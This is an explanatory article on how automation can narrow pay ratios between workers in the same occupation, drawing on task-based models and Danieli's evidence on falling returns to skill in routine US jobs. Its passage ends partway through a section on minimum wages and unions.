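# Automation and pay gaps inside occupations: how technology can narrow wage ratios between people doing the same work

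## Tasks, occupations and pay gaps between people doing the same work

Wage compression is a fall in the ratio of higher-paid workers' pay to lower-paid workers' pay. It can happen across a whole economy or among people who hold the same job, such as the fastest and slowest clerks in one office. Economists have studied automation mainly as a cause of wider pay gaps, especially between university graduates and people with less schooling. The models they use treat production as a set of tasks. If some assumptions are changed, the same kind of model predicts that new technology will narrow the pay gap between people who do the same work.

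### Tasks and automation

A task is a unit of work that contributes to output and that a person, a machine or both together can do. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a smartphone. Producing one involves designing it, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking quality, keeping inventory, and marketing, shipping and selling the phone. For assembly alone, a firm can choose between craft workers, low-skill workers, robots, and a mixture of people and computerised equipment.

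An occupation is a bundle of tasks that the same worker performs. A customer service representative answers calls, looks up accounts, writes notes and calms angry customers, and employers normally hire one person to do all of these tasks.

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, count as automation any technology that lets machines or algorithms do tasks that firms previously gave to people. This can happen without anyone losing a job, since the firm may move the worker to other tasks or hire fewer newcomers. A tool that helps a worker do a task better, but leaves the task with the worker, does not automate it. Satellite navigation improves a driver's route-finding, but the driver still drives, and a better drill raises a worker's output but the worker still does the drilling. The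 distinction depends on how finely the work is divided into tasks. If route-finding counts as a separate task, the navigation device has automated it, and the driver has fewer tasks to do.

### Measuring a pay gap

The wage ratio is one worker's hourly pay divided by another's. If one worker earns $30 an hour and another earns $20, the ratio is 1.5. If both get a 10% rise, the gap in dollars grows from $10 to $11, but the ratio stays at 1.5. Economists often use the logarithm of wages because it turns ratios into differences (ln 30 − ln 20 = ln 1.5, or about 0.41). An equal percentage change for everybody moves all log wages by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

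A common measure of pay gaps across a whole workforce is the 90/10 ratio. It divides the wage at the 90th percentile, which 10 per cent of workers earn more than, by the wage at the 10th percentile, which 10 per cent earn less than. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) puts the 10th percentile for full-time American employees at $634 a week in the third quarter of 2026, the median at $1,232 and the 90th percentile at $2,919, which gives a 90/10 ratio of about 4.6.

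Pay gaps inside a single occupation are smaller than the national gap but still substantial. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, which draws on the Bureau's data for 2025, puts American customer service representatives at $15.27 an hour at the 10th percentile and $30.57 at the 90th, a ratio of 2.0. The comparison with the national figure is rough, since that figure uses the weekly earnings of full-time staff rather than hourly pay. Still, the ratio is close to the one between the median full-time worker in management and professional jobs ($1,671 a week) and the median in service jobs ($811).

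Inequality in log wages splits exactly into a part between occupations and a part within them:

Var(ln w) = Σ sⱼ (mⱼ − m)² + Σ sⱼ vⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of workers in occupation j, mⱼ is their average log wage, m is the average log wage of all workers, and vⱼ is the variance of log wages within the occupation. The first sum is inequality between occupations and the second is inequality within them. A technology can reduce vⱼ in one occupation while pushing the average wages of different occupations further apart, so narrower pay gaps within occupations do not guarantee lower wage inequality overall.

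People with the same job title can also do different tasks. Customer service representatives work in nearly every industry, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and some of the variation in their pay is between people who do different tasks. It therefore helps to distinguish within-task compression, which narrows pay gaps among people doing the same task, from within-occupation compression, which narrows them among people holding the same job.

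### Why pay differs inside a job

People in the same occupation may earn different amounts because of skill, working conditions or rents. A rent is the part of a wage above what the same worker could earn elsewhere. The definition in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) excludes extra pay for hazards or poor amenities and the high wages of people with specialised skills. The paper lists bargaining, licensing rules, social norms and "efficiency wages" as possible sources of rents. Efficiency wages are wages that an employer sets above the going rate, for instance to keep effort up. More people want such jobs than can have them, because a firm that must pay above the going rate also hires fewer people.

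In a call centre where the usual wage is $20 an hour, one employee might earn $30 because she resolves 50% more calls than her colleagues. Another, who is no faster than the rest, might earn $24 for working nights. A third, who works days at the usual speed, might earn $25 at a different company because a union contract there sets the rate. These gaps look alike in a table of wages, but new technology would affect them very differently. Software that helps slower staff catch up could reduce the first worker's premium but would not change the night-shift premium. If the unionised company automated its call centre and the third worker moved to an employer paying the usual wage, that worker would lose $5 an hour even though nobody's skill had changed.

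### The competitive benchmark

The simplest case leaves out rents and bad conditions and keeps only skill. The version here follows the economist Oren Danieli. In Danieli (2026), in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, a worker with skill θ produces φ(θ) units an hour, each unit sells at price p, and competition between employers drives the hourly wage to the value of the worker's output:

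w = p · φ(θ)

An employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival who could pay more and still make a profit. An employer who offered more would lose money. Now compare two workers, a and b, who do the same task:

w_b / w_a = [p · φ(θ_b)] / [p · φ(θ_a)] = φ(θ_b) / φ(θ_a)

The price cancels out of the wage ratio only if a unit of output is worth the same whoever made it, so that three units from one strong worker can replace three units from several weak ones. The ratio then depends only on the workers' relative output.

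Suppose the weaker worker makes 2 units an hour, the stronger one makes 3, and each unit sells for $10. A new technology doubles the output of both. Buyers will probably not buy twice as much at the old price, so the price falls. How far it falls depends on how much more they buy as the product gets cheaper.

| | Price per unit | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in dollars | Wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
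| Before (2 and 3 units an hour) | $10 | $20 | $30 | $10 | 1.5 |
| After (4 and 6 units), price falls to $6 | $6 | $24 | $36 | $12 | 1.5 |
| After (4 and 6 units), price falls to $4 | $4 | $16 | $24 | $8 | 1.5 |

Both workers gain at $6 and lose at $4, but their pay ratio stays at 1.5. Anything else that affects these workers only through the price, such as cheap imports or a change in fashion, also leaves the ratio unchanged.

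The pay ratio can therefore narrow only if the technology changes the workers' relative output or one of the benchmark's assumptions fails. If the technology had added one unit an hour to each worker's output instead of doubling it, the two workers would make 3 and 4 units, and the ratio would drop to 1.33 at any price. The assumptions fail if workers do several tasks, each with its own price, because the prices may then no longer cancel out of the ratio. They also fail if pay contains rents or doesn't follow output.

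The equation compares two particular people who both stay in the task, whereas an occupation's 90/10 ratio covers whoever holds the job at the time. The ratio can therefore fall because the best-paid people left, even if relative pay did not change among those who stayed.

### What standard task models leave out

The best-known task models are about pay gaps between groups of workers. In these models, firms give each task to whoever can do it at the lowest cost per unit, which is the hourly wage divided by hourly output. If one group earns $20 an hour and makes 4 units, each unit costs $5. If a more skilled group earns $30 and makes 5 units, each costs $6. Firms give the task to the first group, even though the second is better at it, because the second group's lead is larger in other tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage. If a machine can do the work for $4 a unit, firms give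 the task to the machine instead.

In this kind of model, everybody in a group has the same productivity and the same basic wage, and only one group performs any given task, apart from exact ties in cost. People with different skill therefore never do the same task, so there is no pay gap within a task for technology to narrow. The model that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor published in 2011 has three groups, of low, middle and high skill, and the more skilled groups have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. Automating the middle group's tasks lowers its pay relative to both other groups, but by the same percentage for every member. Danieli calls such a technology skill-neutral.

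Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for any number of groups and derive an equation for the change in each group's wage. In the simple case where groups do not compete for each other's tasks, it reads:

d ln w = (1/λ) · d ln y + ((λ − 1)/λ) · d ln A − (1/λ) · D

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, λ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The first term contains total output, y, and is common to all groups. When automation makes production cheaper and the economy grows, everybody's wage rises. The second term covers better tools, where A is the group's productivity in the tasks it keeps. Its sign depends on λ. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other (λ below one), the price of what the group makes falls by more than its output rises, as in the last row of the table above, and its pay falls relative to that of other groups.

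The last term is the displacement effect. D is task displacement, the share of the group's work that machines take over, with each task weighted by its importance. Displacement lowers the group's wage relative to others for any value of λ. For example, if λ is 0.5, one group loses 5% of its tasks to machines, and total output rises by 1%, then output growth raises all wages by about 2% and displacement lowers the exposed group's wage by about 10%. The exposed group's wage therefore falls by about 8%, while the wage of a group that lost no tasks rises by about 2%. In the full model, displaced workers also compete for other groups' tasks, which pushes down those groups' wages.

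Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were native or immigrant, and found that task displacement explains 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016. Using similar data for the same years, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. The groups that lost tasks were mostly less educated, so the pay gaps between groups widened. If automation had displaced the best-paid groups instead, the same term in the equation would have narrowed those gaps.

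But these estimates all concern the average pay of groups. Two native-born white women of the same age and education are in the same group, so the regressions cannot explain why one earns $30 an hour and the other $20.

### Four routes to narrower gaps

More recent models add what the standard ones leave out, and they contain four separate ways in which technology can compress pay among people doing similar work:

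1. Technology can replace skill within a task, which raises the output of weaker workers by a larger percentage than that of stronger ones, as in Danieli's account of routine jobs.
2. A machine can take over one task in a bundle and so remove the part of the job in which the stronger workers had their lead, a possibility that follows from models by Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, where workers either do a task or delegate it to the machine, and by Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, where automation shifts the mix of tasks within each occupation.
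3. The removal of tasks can change how much expertise a job requires, and with it who can enter the job and what it pays, as Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue.
4. Automation can eliminate the jobs that pay rents, so that the people who held them drop back towards the wages of similar workers elsewhere, which is the mechanism in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2025 paper.

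## When technology replaces skill within a task

Cashiers used to add up prices themselves, so those who were quick with figures had an advantage. Tills now do the sums, which helps slower cashiers more than quick ones. Danieli lists similar changes in other routine jobs. Administrators no longer need to memorise procedures or customer details that are on a computer, and production workers rarely need physical strength now that machines do the heavy work. In each case, workers stay in the job, but technology replaces a skill they used to need.

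Under the competitive benchmark, a technology narrows the pay ratio between two workers if it raises the less productive worker's output by a larger percentage. Danieli's first theorem turns this into a condition on how skill and technology combine.

### A condition for narrower pay

Let a worker's hourly output be φ(θ, τ), where θ is the worker's skill and τ is the level of technology. Output rises with both. Everybody in the occupation works with the same technology, so the benchmark's wage equation becomes:

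w = p · φ(θ, τ)

The return to skill is ∂ ln φ/∂θ, the percentage by which output (and so pay) rises with an extra unit of skill. Danieli's condition concerns how this return changes as technology improves:

ε = ∂² ln φ / ∂θ ∂τ

Danieli proves that the sign of ε determines how a rise in τ affects the ratio of a more skilled worker's wage to a less skilled worker's wage in the same occupation. If ε is negative, the technology is skill-replacing and the ratio falls. If ε is zero, the technology is skill-neutral and the ratio does not change. If ε is positive, the technology is skill-enhancing and the ratio rises.

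The result follows from the wage equation in a few steps. Taking the logarithm of the wage ratio removes the price:

ln(w_b / w_a) = ln φ(θ_b, τ) − ln φ(θ_a, τ)

The right-hand side is the return to skill added up over every skill level between the two workers. Differentiating with respect to τ gives

d ln(w_b / w_a) / dτ = ∫ ε dθ, from θ_a to θ_b

and this integral is negative if ε is negative everywhere between the two workers.

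Danieli assumes that ε has the same sign for all workers at any given level of technology. Without that assumption, the integral still gives the right answer for each pair of workers, but the answer may differ between pairs. For example, the same software could narrow the pay gap between weak and average clerks but widen the one between average clerks and the best.

### Where the sign comes from

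Danieli describes two ways a technology could be skill-replacing. In one, a job consists of several tasks, and a machine takes over some of them completely. Workers then spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. The technology is skill-replacing if the automated tasks needed more skill than the average task in the job.

Suppose a cashier adds up each customer's bill and then packs the bags. The weaker of two cashiers takes 3 minutes to add up a bill and 2 minutes to pack, and so serves 12 customers an hour. The stronger one takes 1 minute to add and 1.5 minutes to pack, and serves 24. Their output ratio is 2. If a till takes over the adding, the weaker cashier can serve 30 customers an hour and the stronger one 40, and the ratio falls to 1.33. If a machine had taken over the packing instead, they would serve 20 and 60, and the ratio would rise to 3. Both machines make both cashiers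 faster, but adding is where the stronger one had the bigger lead. (The same person is better at both tasks here. The arithmetic is harder when different people are good at different tasks.)

In the other case the worker keeps all the tasks, and the equipment gets better or more plentiful. What matters then is how easily technology can stand in for skill, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Take one worker with a skill of 1 and another with a skill of 3, and let the technology level rise from 1 to 5. The outcome depends on the formula that turns skill and technology into output:

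| Output formula | Elasticity of substitution | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = θ + τ | Infinite | 2 → 6 | 4 → 8 | 2 → 1.33 |
| φ = √(θτ) | 1 | 1 → 2.24 | 1.73 → 3.87 | 1.73 → 1.73 |
| φ = θτ/(θ + τ) | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 1.88 | 1.5 → 2.25 |

With the first formula, the better technology adds four units to each worker's hourly output, which triples the weaker worker's output but only doubles the stronger one's. With the second, both workers' output rises by 124%. With the third, skill and technology complement each other, and poor equipment limits the stronger worker more. For example, a fast typist gains more than a slow one from a keyboard that no longer jams.

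All three formulas belong to a family that Danieli (2022), in *Revisiting U.S. Wage Inequality at the Bottom 50%*, used in an earlier version of the theorem:

φ = (θˢ + τˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between skill and technology. The sum has s = 1 and the third formula has s = −1. As σ approaches one, the workers' relative output approaches that of the square-root formula. Differentiating ln φ first by θ and then by τ gives

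ε = [(1 − σ)/σ] · (θτ)^(−1/σ) / (θˢ + τˢ)²

The right-hand side has the same sign as 1 − σ, because everything else in it is positive. So in this family the technology is skill-replacing if σ is above one and skill-enhancing if σ is below one. With an elasticity of 2, the ratio in the example still narrows, but only from 1.87 to 1.50.

The reason is that a 1 per cent increase in skill raises output by θˢ/(θˢ + τˢ) per cent. If σ is above one, this fraction shrinks as technology improves. In the sum, the stronger worker's skill supplies 3 of her 4 units at first but only 3 of her 8 units later. With unlimited technology, the wage ratio would fall to 1. If σ is below one, unlimited technology would raise the ratio to 3, the ratio of the two skills, because equipment would no longer limit anyone's output.

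Outside this family, the elasticity does not always predict how technology changes the wage ratio. If φ = 1 + θτ, the elasticity between skill and technology is one, just as it is for √(θτ), but the wage ratio in the example rises from 2 to 2.67. The 2026 theorem uses ε instead and covers this case. Skill has no natural unit, but the sign of ε is the same on any scale that gives more skilled people higher numbers.

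The pay ratio can narrow whether everyone gains, everyone loses, or some gain and others lose. Suppose the price of a unit in the sum example falls from $10 to $4 as output expands. The weaker worker's pay rises from $20 to $24 an hour, while the stronger worker's falls from $40 to $32. If the price had fallen only to $8, both would have gained, and the ratio would still have dropped to 1.33.

The theory does not determine the sign of ε. Danieli notes that an earlier model of routine work, by Jaewon Jung and Jean Mercenier, assumed a skill-enhancing technology, and acknowledges in the 2022 version that there are counterexamples to the example of cashiers and their tills. The evidence for a negative sign in routine jobs therefore has to come from pay data, in which Danieli finds a falling return to skill.

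### Lowering the skill a task requires

Danieli's τ is a general level of technology. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, separate three things that a technology can do to a single task. In their model a worker's output in a task is

y = ℓ · γ · f(h, r) + m · k

The first part is the worker's contribution. It depends on the share of working time spent on the task (ℓ), how productive human labour is in the task (γ), and how well the worker's skills (h) match the skill the task requires (r). The second part is the machine's contribution, which is the amount of capital (k) times its productivity (m). It is present only if a machine can do the task.

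Augmentation raises γ, which multiplies the output of everyone who does the task by the same number, so their pay ratio doesn't change. Automation makes machines able to do the task. Althoff and Reichardt assume that a machine is then cheaper than any worker, so people stop doing the task and no pay gap within it remains. Simplification lowers r, the skill required to do the task, which raises the productivity of less skilled workers more than that of highly skilled ones.

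A simple matching rule, cruder than the one Althoff and Reichardt estimate, shows the difference between augmentation and simplification. Suppose workers whose skill h meets the task's requirement r are fully productive, and those who fall short produce in proportion to h/r. If the task requires a skill of 4, a worker with a skill of 2 is half as productive as a worker with a skill of 4, and the wage ratio is 2. An augmenting tool that doubles γ doubles both workers' output and keeps the ratio at 2. A simplifying tool that lowers the requirement to 2.5 leaves the more skilled worker's output unchanged but raises the other's from 50% to 80% of full productivity, so the ratio falls to 1.25.

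Althoff and Reichardt note that simplification is equivalent to augmentation that favours the less skilled, so it fits Danieli's category of skill-replacing technology. In their more detailed model, workers have several skills, including verbal, mathematical and manual ones, and each task has a separate requirement for each skill. A tool that drafts letters, for example, may lower the verbal requirement of a clerk's task but not the mathematical one. It then narrows the pay gap between good and bad writers but not between those who differ only in arithmetic. The model also allows for technologies that raise a requirement, which they call "complication".

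Simplification also lowers average skill over time, because in this model people learn by doing tasks that demand more skill than they have. An easier task lets a beginner catch up with an expert sooner, but the beginner learns less from it. In the model's projections for AI, this loss of skill slows growth, and simplification is also the main reason pay gaps narrow.

### Machines that need a cheaper operator

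If a machine makes a task easier, the employer may no longer need as skilled a worker to do it. Downey (2021), in *Partial automation and the technology-enabled deskilling of routine jobs*, argues that much of what economists call the automation of middle-wage work is only partial. The technology simplifies the task, but a less skilled worker still has to do it. The cost of automating is therefore the price of the machine plus the wage of its operator.

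Suppose a skilled clerk earns $30 an hour for tracking a warehouse's shipments. With software that costs $14 an hour, a less skilled clerk who earns $14 could track just as many. Together they cost $28, so the firm buys the software. If a minimum wage raised the less skilled clerk's pay to $17, the total would be $31 and the firm would keep the skilled clerk. The higher minimum wage would then protect the better-paid job from automation, although people often argue that raising it makes firms automate low-paid jobs.

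An earlier draft, *Partial Automation* (Downey 2015), gives three American examples: clerks who keep production and inventory records, statistical clerks, and workers who process photographs. Inventory software, spreadsheets and digital photography made their work much simpler in the 1980s and 1990s. Yet each occupation's share of total employment stayed the same or rose, while the fraction of its workers in the bottom fifth of the national wage distribution nearly tripled.

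These figures are consistent with firms replacing skilled workers with cheaper ones, but pay cuts for existing staff could also have produced them. Downey's evidence on industries helps to separate the two explanations. In 26 industries where middle-wage occupations dominated in 1990, average pay fell by about 6% relative to other industries after 1993. Changes in the workers' education, age and other recorded characteristics would alone have predicted a fall of more than 4%. So most of the relative decline came with a change in who worked in these industries, rather than lower pay for the same kind of worker.

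Downey then tested the link with the minimum wage by comparing industries within states, because states with high and low minimum wages differ in many other ways. In some industries, computers let low-wage workers do routine tasks that better-paid people used to do, while in others they are of little use to such workers. If the argument is right, a low minimum wage should encourage firms to adopt technology mainly in the first kind of industry. To tell the two kinds apart, Downey measured how many low-skilled workers in each industry used a computer and how many did tasks that a computer would help with. Downey measured technology adoption by the number of IT workers an industry employed. The comparison controlled for anything that affected a whole state in a given year and anything that affected an industry nationwide.

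In the 2015 draft, a minimum wage $1 lower raised technology use in the average industry by 30% and reduced routine workers' share of the wage bill by one percentage point, or 3.3%. Both effects are relative to a hypothetical industry in which low-wage workers and computers do not complement each other, so they are not the total effect of cutting the minimum wage. The version published in 2021 instead uses variation in the minimum wage that comes from price differences between states, and again finds that a low minimum wage increases the automation of routine jobs.

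This is good evidence that the new machines need low-paid operators, since firms would otherwise have no reason to care about their wages. It is weaker evidence about wage compression, because Downey measured technology adoption and the routine share of the wage bill, not the pay ratio between two people doing the same task.

### What the pay result assumes

Danieli's theorem assumes that workers are paid their marginal product, the value of what they add. If a union contract instead sets pay at $20 an hour for junior clerks and $30 for senior ones, software that makes them equally fast will leave the pay ratio at 1.5 for as long as the contract lasts.

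The cost of the machine can also keep the pay ratio from narrowing when the output ratio does. The equation w = p · φ(θ, τ) assumes that workers receive the full value of what they produce with the technology and pay nothing for it. In the example where φ = θ + τ, if each unit always sells for $5, the two workers earn $10 and $20 an hour before the improvement and produce goods worth $30 and $40 an hour after it. If the better machine costs the employer an extra $20 an hour for each worker, only $10 and $20 are left for wages, and the ratio is back at 2. A fixed cost per worker is a larger share of the less productive worker's revenue. Althoff and Reichardt also subtract the cost of capital from wages, but firms in their model give more capital to more productive workers, so the cost is the same fraction of each worker's revenue and cancels out of the ratio.

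Danieli also assumes that workers of different skill are perfect substitutes, so that enough weaker workers can replace a stronger one. This is plausible for scanning groceries but less so for work where quality matters. Suppose customers regard the stronger worker's output as a different product, and the two products start at the same price. The technology in the sum example raises the weaker worker's output by 50% relative to the stronger one's, which lowers the relative price of the weaker worker's product. If the elasticity of substitution between the two products is 2, and the number of workers of each kind stays the same, the wage ratio falls from 2 to 1.63 rather than to 1.33. If the elasticity is 0.5, the relative price falls so far that the wage ratio rises to 3, even though the gap in output has narrowed.

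Teamwork also complicates pay ratios. In one version of their model, Benzell and Myers multiply workers' outputs together to get the firm's output, so one person's mistake reduces the value of everyone else's work. What a worker adds then depends on their colleagues, and two workers' pay ratio can't be worked out from their own output alone.

Finally, the theorem applies to people who stay in the occupation. In Danieli's model, the most skilled routine workers leave because other jobs still reward their skill. In the earlier example, the price fell from $10 to $4 and the stronger worker's pay dropped from $40 to $32. If she can earn $38 in another occupation, she will leave, and the ratio of her pay to that of the colleague who stays and now earns $24 will be 1.58 rather than 1.33. Statistics on the occupation would no longer include her, and would show a larger narrowing than either ratio.

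Newcomers have the opposite effect on the statistics. A person with zero skill could have earned $10 an hour in the occupation before the improvement and can earn $20 after it. If such people join and the stronger worker stays, the ratio of the highest to the lowest pay in the occupation is 1.6, even though the ratio between the two original workers' pay has fallen to 1.33. To test the theorem, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, as Danieli does with an American survey that covers 1980 to 2017.

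## Computers and the shrinking pay gap in clerical, sales and production jobs

Between the late 1980s and about 2000, the median wage in the United States fell relative to both high and low wages, which economists call wage polarization. Many blamed computers, which were taking over routine work such as record-keeping and repetitive assembly. In the standard models, automation is skill-neutral, meaning that it lowers pay by the same percentage for everyone in a routine job. Danieli argues that these models do not fit three facts.

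Wages fell mostly in the middle of the distribution. An equal percentage pay cut for all routine workers should have lowered wages throughout the bottom half, because routine workers were spread across it. Wages in the middle also stopped falling behind around 2000, although routine employment kept shrinking. Average pay in routine jobs dropped only slightly, while employment in them fell a lot.

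These facts about pay are separate from the better-known idea that middle-wage jobs are disappearing while low-wage and high-wage jobs multiply. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) doubt that this happened. They sorted workers by their own hourly pay instead of by occupation. Since 1973, the share of workers earning middle wages had fallen and the share earning high wages had risen strongly, but the share earning low wages had declined slightly. Danieli's argument is about relative pay and does not require low-wage jobs to have grown.

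### Who holds routine jobs

In Danieli's model, people choose between abstract, routine and manual jobs. Managers, professionals and technicians do abstract jobs. Administrative staff, production workers and machine operators do routine jobs. Manual jobs are mainly in services, but Danieli also includes sales and farm work. Skill raises pay most in abstract jobs, less in routine jobs and least in manual jobs. Each worker takes whichever job pays them most, so at first the least skilled do manual work, the most skilled do abstract work, and those in between do routine work.

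Suppose five workers could earn these hourly wages, before and after a skill-replacing technology arrives in routine jobs:

| Worker | Manual job | Routine job, before | Routine job, after | Abstract job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (least skilled) | $12 | $11 | $11.50 | $6 |
| Ben | $13 | $14 | $14.50 | $9 |
| Cara | $14 | $18 | $17 | $15 |
| Dan | $15 | $23 | $20.50 | $22 |
| Eve (most skilled) | $16 | $29 | $25 | $34 |

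Before the change, Ben, Cara and Dan do routine work. The technology raises everyone's output in routine jobs, but Ben's by the largest percentage. The price of routine output falls, because customers need it in combination with abstract and manual output and do not want much more of it on its own. Ben gains slightly, Cara loses a dollar, and Dan moves to an abstract job for $22. Ann and Eve earn what they did before, so pay has fallen in the middle relative to both ends. (In the full model, pay in manual and abstract jobs also rises relative to routine pay.)

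The ratio of Cara's pay to Ben's drops from 1.29 to 1.17. The ratio of the highest to the lowest pay among routine workers drops much further, from 1.64 to 1.17, because Dan has left the group. Average routine pay need not fall much in the model, since gains for workers like Ben can offset losses for workers like Cara. This explains the puzzle about average pay less well than the one about the middle, because the average also falls when people like Dan leave.

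If the technology keeps improving, skill eventually matters less in routine jobs than in manual ones. Suppose routine jobs come to pay about $12.50 to anybody. Ann now prefers routine work to her $12 manual job, while Ben does better in a manual job and Cara in an abstract one. If the price of routine output then falls further and routine pay drops to $12.20, only Ann, the lowest-paid of the five, loses. The same kind of technology that earlier lowered pay in the middle now lowers it at the bottom, but it still narrows pay gaps among routine workers, so its net effect on inequality in the bottom half could go either way.

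### Measuring the return to skill

The model predicts that the return to skill in routine jobs should have fallen, and kept falling after 2000. Danieli tests this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same Americans over many years, by estimating an equation for 1980 to 2017:

ln w = λ + α · θ + β · X + error

Here θ is a worker's skill, which stays the same throughout their career, λ is the general level of pay in an occupational category in a given year, and X is the square of the worker's experience. The return to skill, α, can differ between categories and change from year to year. An ordinary fixed-effects model, the standard way to allow for permanent differences between people, would set α to 1 for every category and year, so the same difference in skill would always produce the same percentage difference in pay. Danieli's version is called an interactive fixed-effects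 model because it multiplies each person's fixed effect by α.

Nobody observes θ directly. The model infers it from a person's wages over time, after allowing for the occupations and years in which they earned them. Many people have only a few recorded wages, so a lucky year can make somebody look more skilled than they are, and such errors would bias the estimate of α. Danieli therefore uses years of schooling as an instrument, a variable that is related to skill but not to the errors. Individual errors largely cancel out in the average for everyone with the same schooling. The estimate for a given category and year is then roughly

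α = (extra log pay per year of schooling) / (extra estimated skill per year of schooling)

If an extra year of schooling goes with 3% more pay and 0.1 more units of skill, α is about 0.3 (0.03 divided by 0.1). The calculation includes skill because the link between schooling and skill also changes. If well-educated routine workers became less skilled than their predecessors, their pay and skill advantages would both shrink, and α could stay the same.

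The method would work even if schooling only revealed who was already skilled and made no one more productive. But schooling must not be related to pay through anything that θ leaves out, such as some social skills. If workers have several kinds of skill, the estimate reflects the return to the ones correlated with schooling. It would therefore not measure the return to physical strength well, one of the skills that Danieli thinks machines have replaced, unless stronger workers had systematically more or less schooling.

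The return to skill in routine jobs fell by about half between its peak in 1987 and 2017, from about 0.6 to 0.3 on a scale where the return in abstract jobs in 1980 is 1. For two routine workers whose skill differs by 0.5, that would reduce the wage ratio from about 1.35 to 1.16. The return in manual jobs hardly changed, and the return in abstract jobs fell much less, mostly after 1994. Danieli finds that the trend within routine jobs comes almost entirely from people who stayed in them, rather than from the best workers leaving. The pay gap between more and less educated routine workers also shrinks in a simpler regression that follows the same workers over time.

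Many economists class sales jobs as routine. Danieli's main analysis does not, but Danieli reports that doing so makes little difference to the main results. In a finer breakdown by occupation, the return to skill fell between 1985 and 1997 in sales, administrative, production and machine-operating jobs, while it rose for managers, professionals, technicians and service workers. Between 1997 and 2011 it fell in every group, but more sharply in routine jobs, and most sharply in administrative ones.

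### A less skilled workforce

Danieli also uses the estimates of θ to track how skilled routine workers are. In the early 1980s, they were about as skilled as the average worker of their generation. By the end of the period, their average had dropped by 0.2 on the skill scale. This had only a small effect on wages because skill added so little to pay in routine jobs by then. Routine workers in 2017 would have earned about 6% more if they had been as skilled as those of 1980.

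Most of the decline in routine employment came from fewer people taking routine jobs, rather than more people leaving them. In the early 1980s, almost half of the middle-skilled people who entered work from outside the labour force went into routine jobs. After 2010, about a third did. The share also fell among the most skilled third of entrants and, more slowly, among the least skilled third.

The timing fits the model only loosely. The return to skill in routine jobs dropped below the return in manual jobs in the 1990s, but the average skill of routine workers did not drop below that of manual workers until 2015, too late to explain why middle wages stopped falling around 2000. Danieli's data on where routine workers stood in the wage distribution are better evidence on this point. Between 1990 and 2000, routine work became less common mainly among people above the 40th percentile of wages,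 and in the next decade mainly among those between the 20th and 40th. By 2000, fewer middle earners were therefore left in routine jobs for the technology to affect. Routine workers still earn more on average than manual workers, whereas in the model's later phase they earn the least. Danieli attributes this difference partly to routine workers' greater experience.

### How much of wage polarization it explains

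The return to skill in routine jobs could have fallen by too little to matter for national wages. Earlier studies concluded that occupations explained little of the change in the middle of the wage distribution, but their methods assumed that the spread of pay within each occupation stayed the same. Danieli measures polarization without this assumption, using the Current Population Survey, a much larger survey of American workers.

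The measure is the skewness of log wages, which is the average cubed distance of workers' log wages from the mean, in standard deviations. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives the most weight to the extremes, so skewness rises when top wages move away from the mean and bottom wages move closer to it, as they did in the 1990s.

Like the variance, skewness splits exactly by occupation, but into three parts instead of two:

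Skewness = Σ sⱼ kⱼ + Σ sⱼ (mⱼ − m)³ + 3 Σ sⱼ (mⱼ − m) vⱼ

The symbols sⱼ, mⱼ, m and vⱼ mean the same as in the earlier variance formula, except that log wages are now rescaled each year to have a standard deviation of one. The new symbol, kⱼ, measures how lopsided pay is inside occupation j. The within part, Σ sⱼ kⱼ, captures changes unrelated to differences between occupations. The between part rises if average pay in routine occupations falls in the way skill-neutral models predict. The correlation part is high when well-paid occupations have wide pay gaps and low-paid ones have narrow gaps. It rises if pay gaps narrow among cashiers or widen among lawyers.

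Danieli concentrates on 1992 to 2002, when the survey's occupational codes did not change:

| Part of skewness | 1992 | 2002 | Change | Share of total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 0.0334 | 0.0397 | 0.0063 | 6.6% |
| Between | −0.0417 | −0.0276 | 0.0141 | 14.9% |
| Correlation | 0.1030 | 0.1777 | 0.0747 | 78.5% |
| Total | 0.0946 | 0.1898 | 0.0951 | 100% |

The correlation part accounts for about 78% of the increase. Holding each occupation's size and average pay at their 1992 levels and changing only the variance of pay inside occupations still produces the whole rise in this part. Changes in pay gaps inside occupations therefore mattered much more for polarization than changes in occupations' average pay.

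Danieli's other main figure is that skill-replacing technology can explain 93% of polarization. This adds the between part to the correlation part, and it is best read as an upper limit because it covers everything that happened along occupational lines, whatever the cause, including the falls in average pay that a skill-neutral technology would produce. About half of the rise in the correlation part also comes from wider pay gaps in high-paying occupations. That leaves roughly 40% of the increase in skewness for narrower gaps in low-paying occupations, and not all of those occupations are routine. In Danieli's model the technology also widens gaps in abstract jobs, because less skilled people like Dan move into them, but pay among managers and professionals might have spread out for many other reasons.

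### Minimum wages, unions and a more uniform workforce

Minimum wages and unions could have produced some of the same changes. A higher minimum wage narrows gaps at the bottom because it raises the lowest pay in low-paid occupations and leaves other pay mostly unchanged. Unions often raise pay in the middle of the distribution, so middle wages can fall back towards low ones when unions decline.

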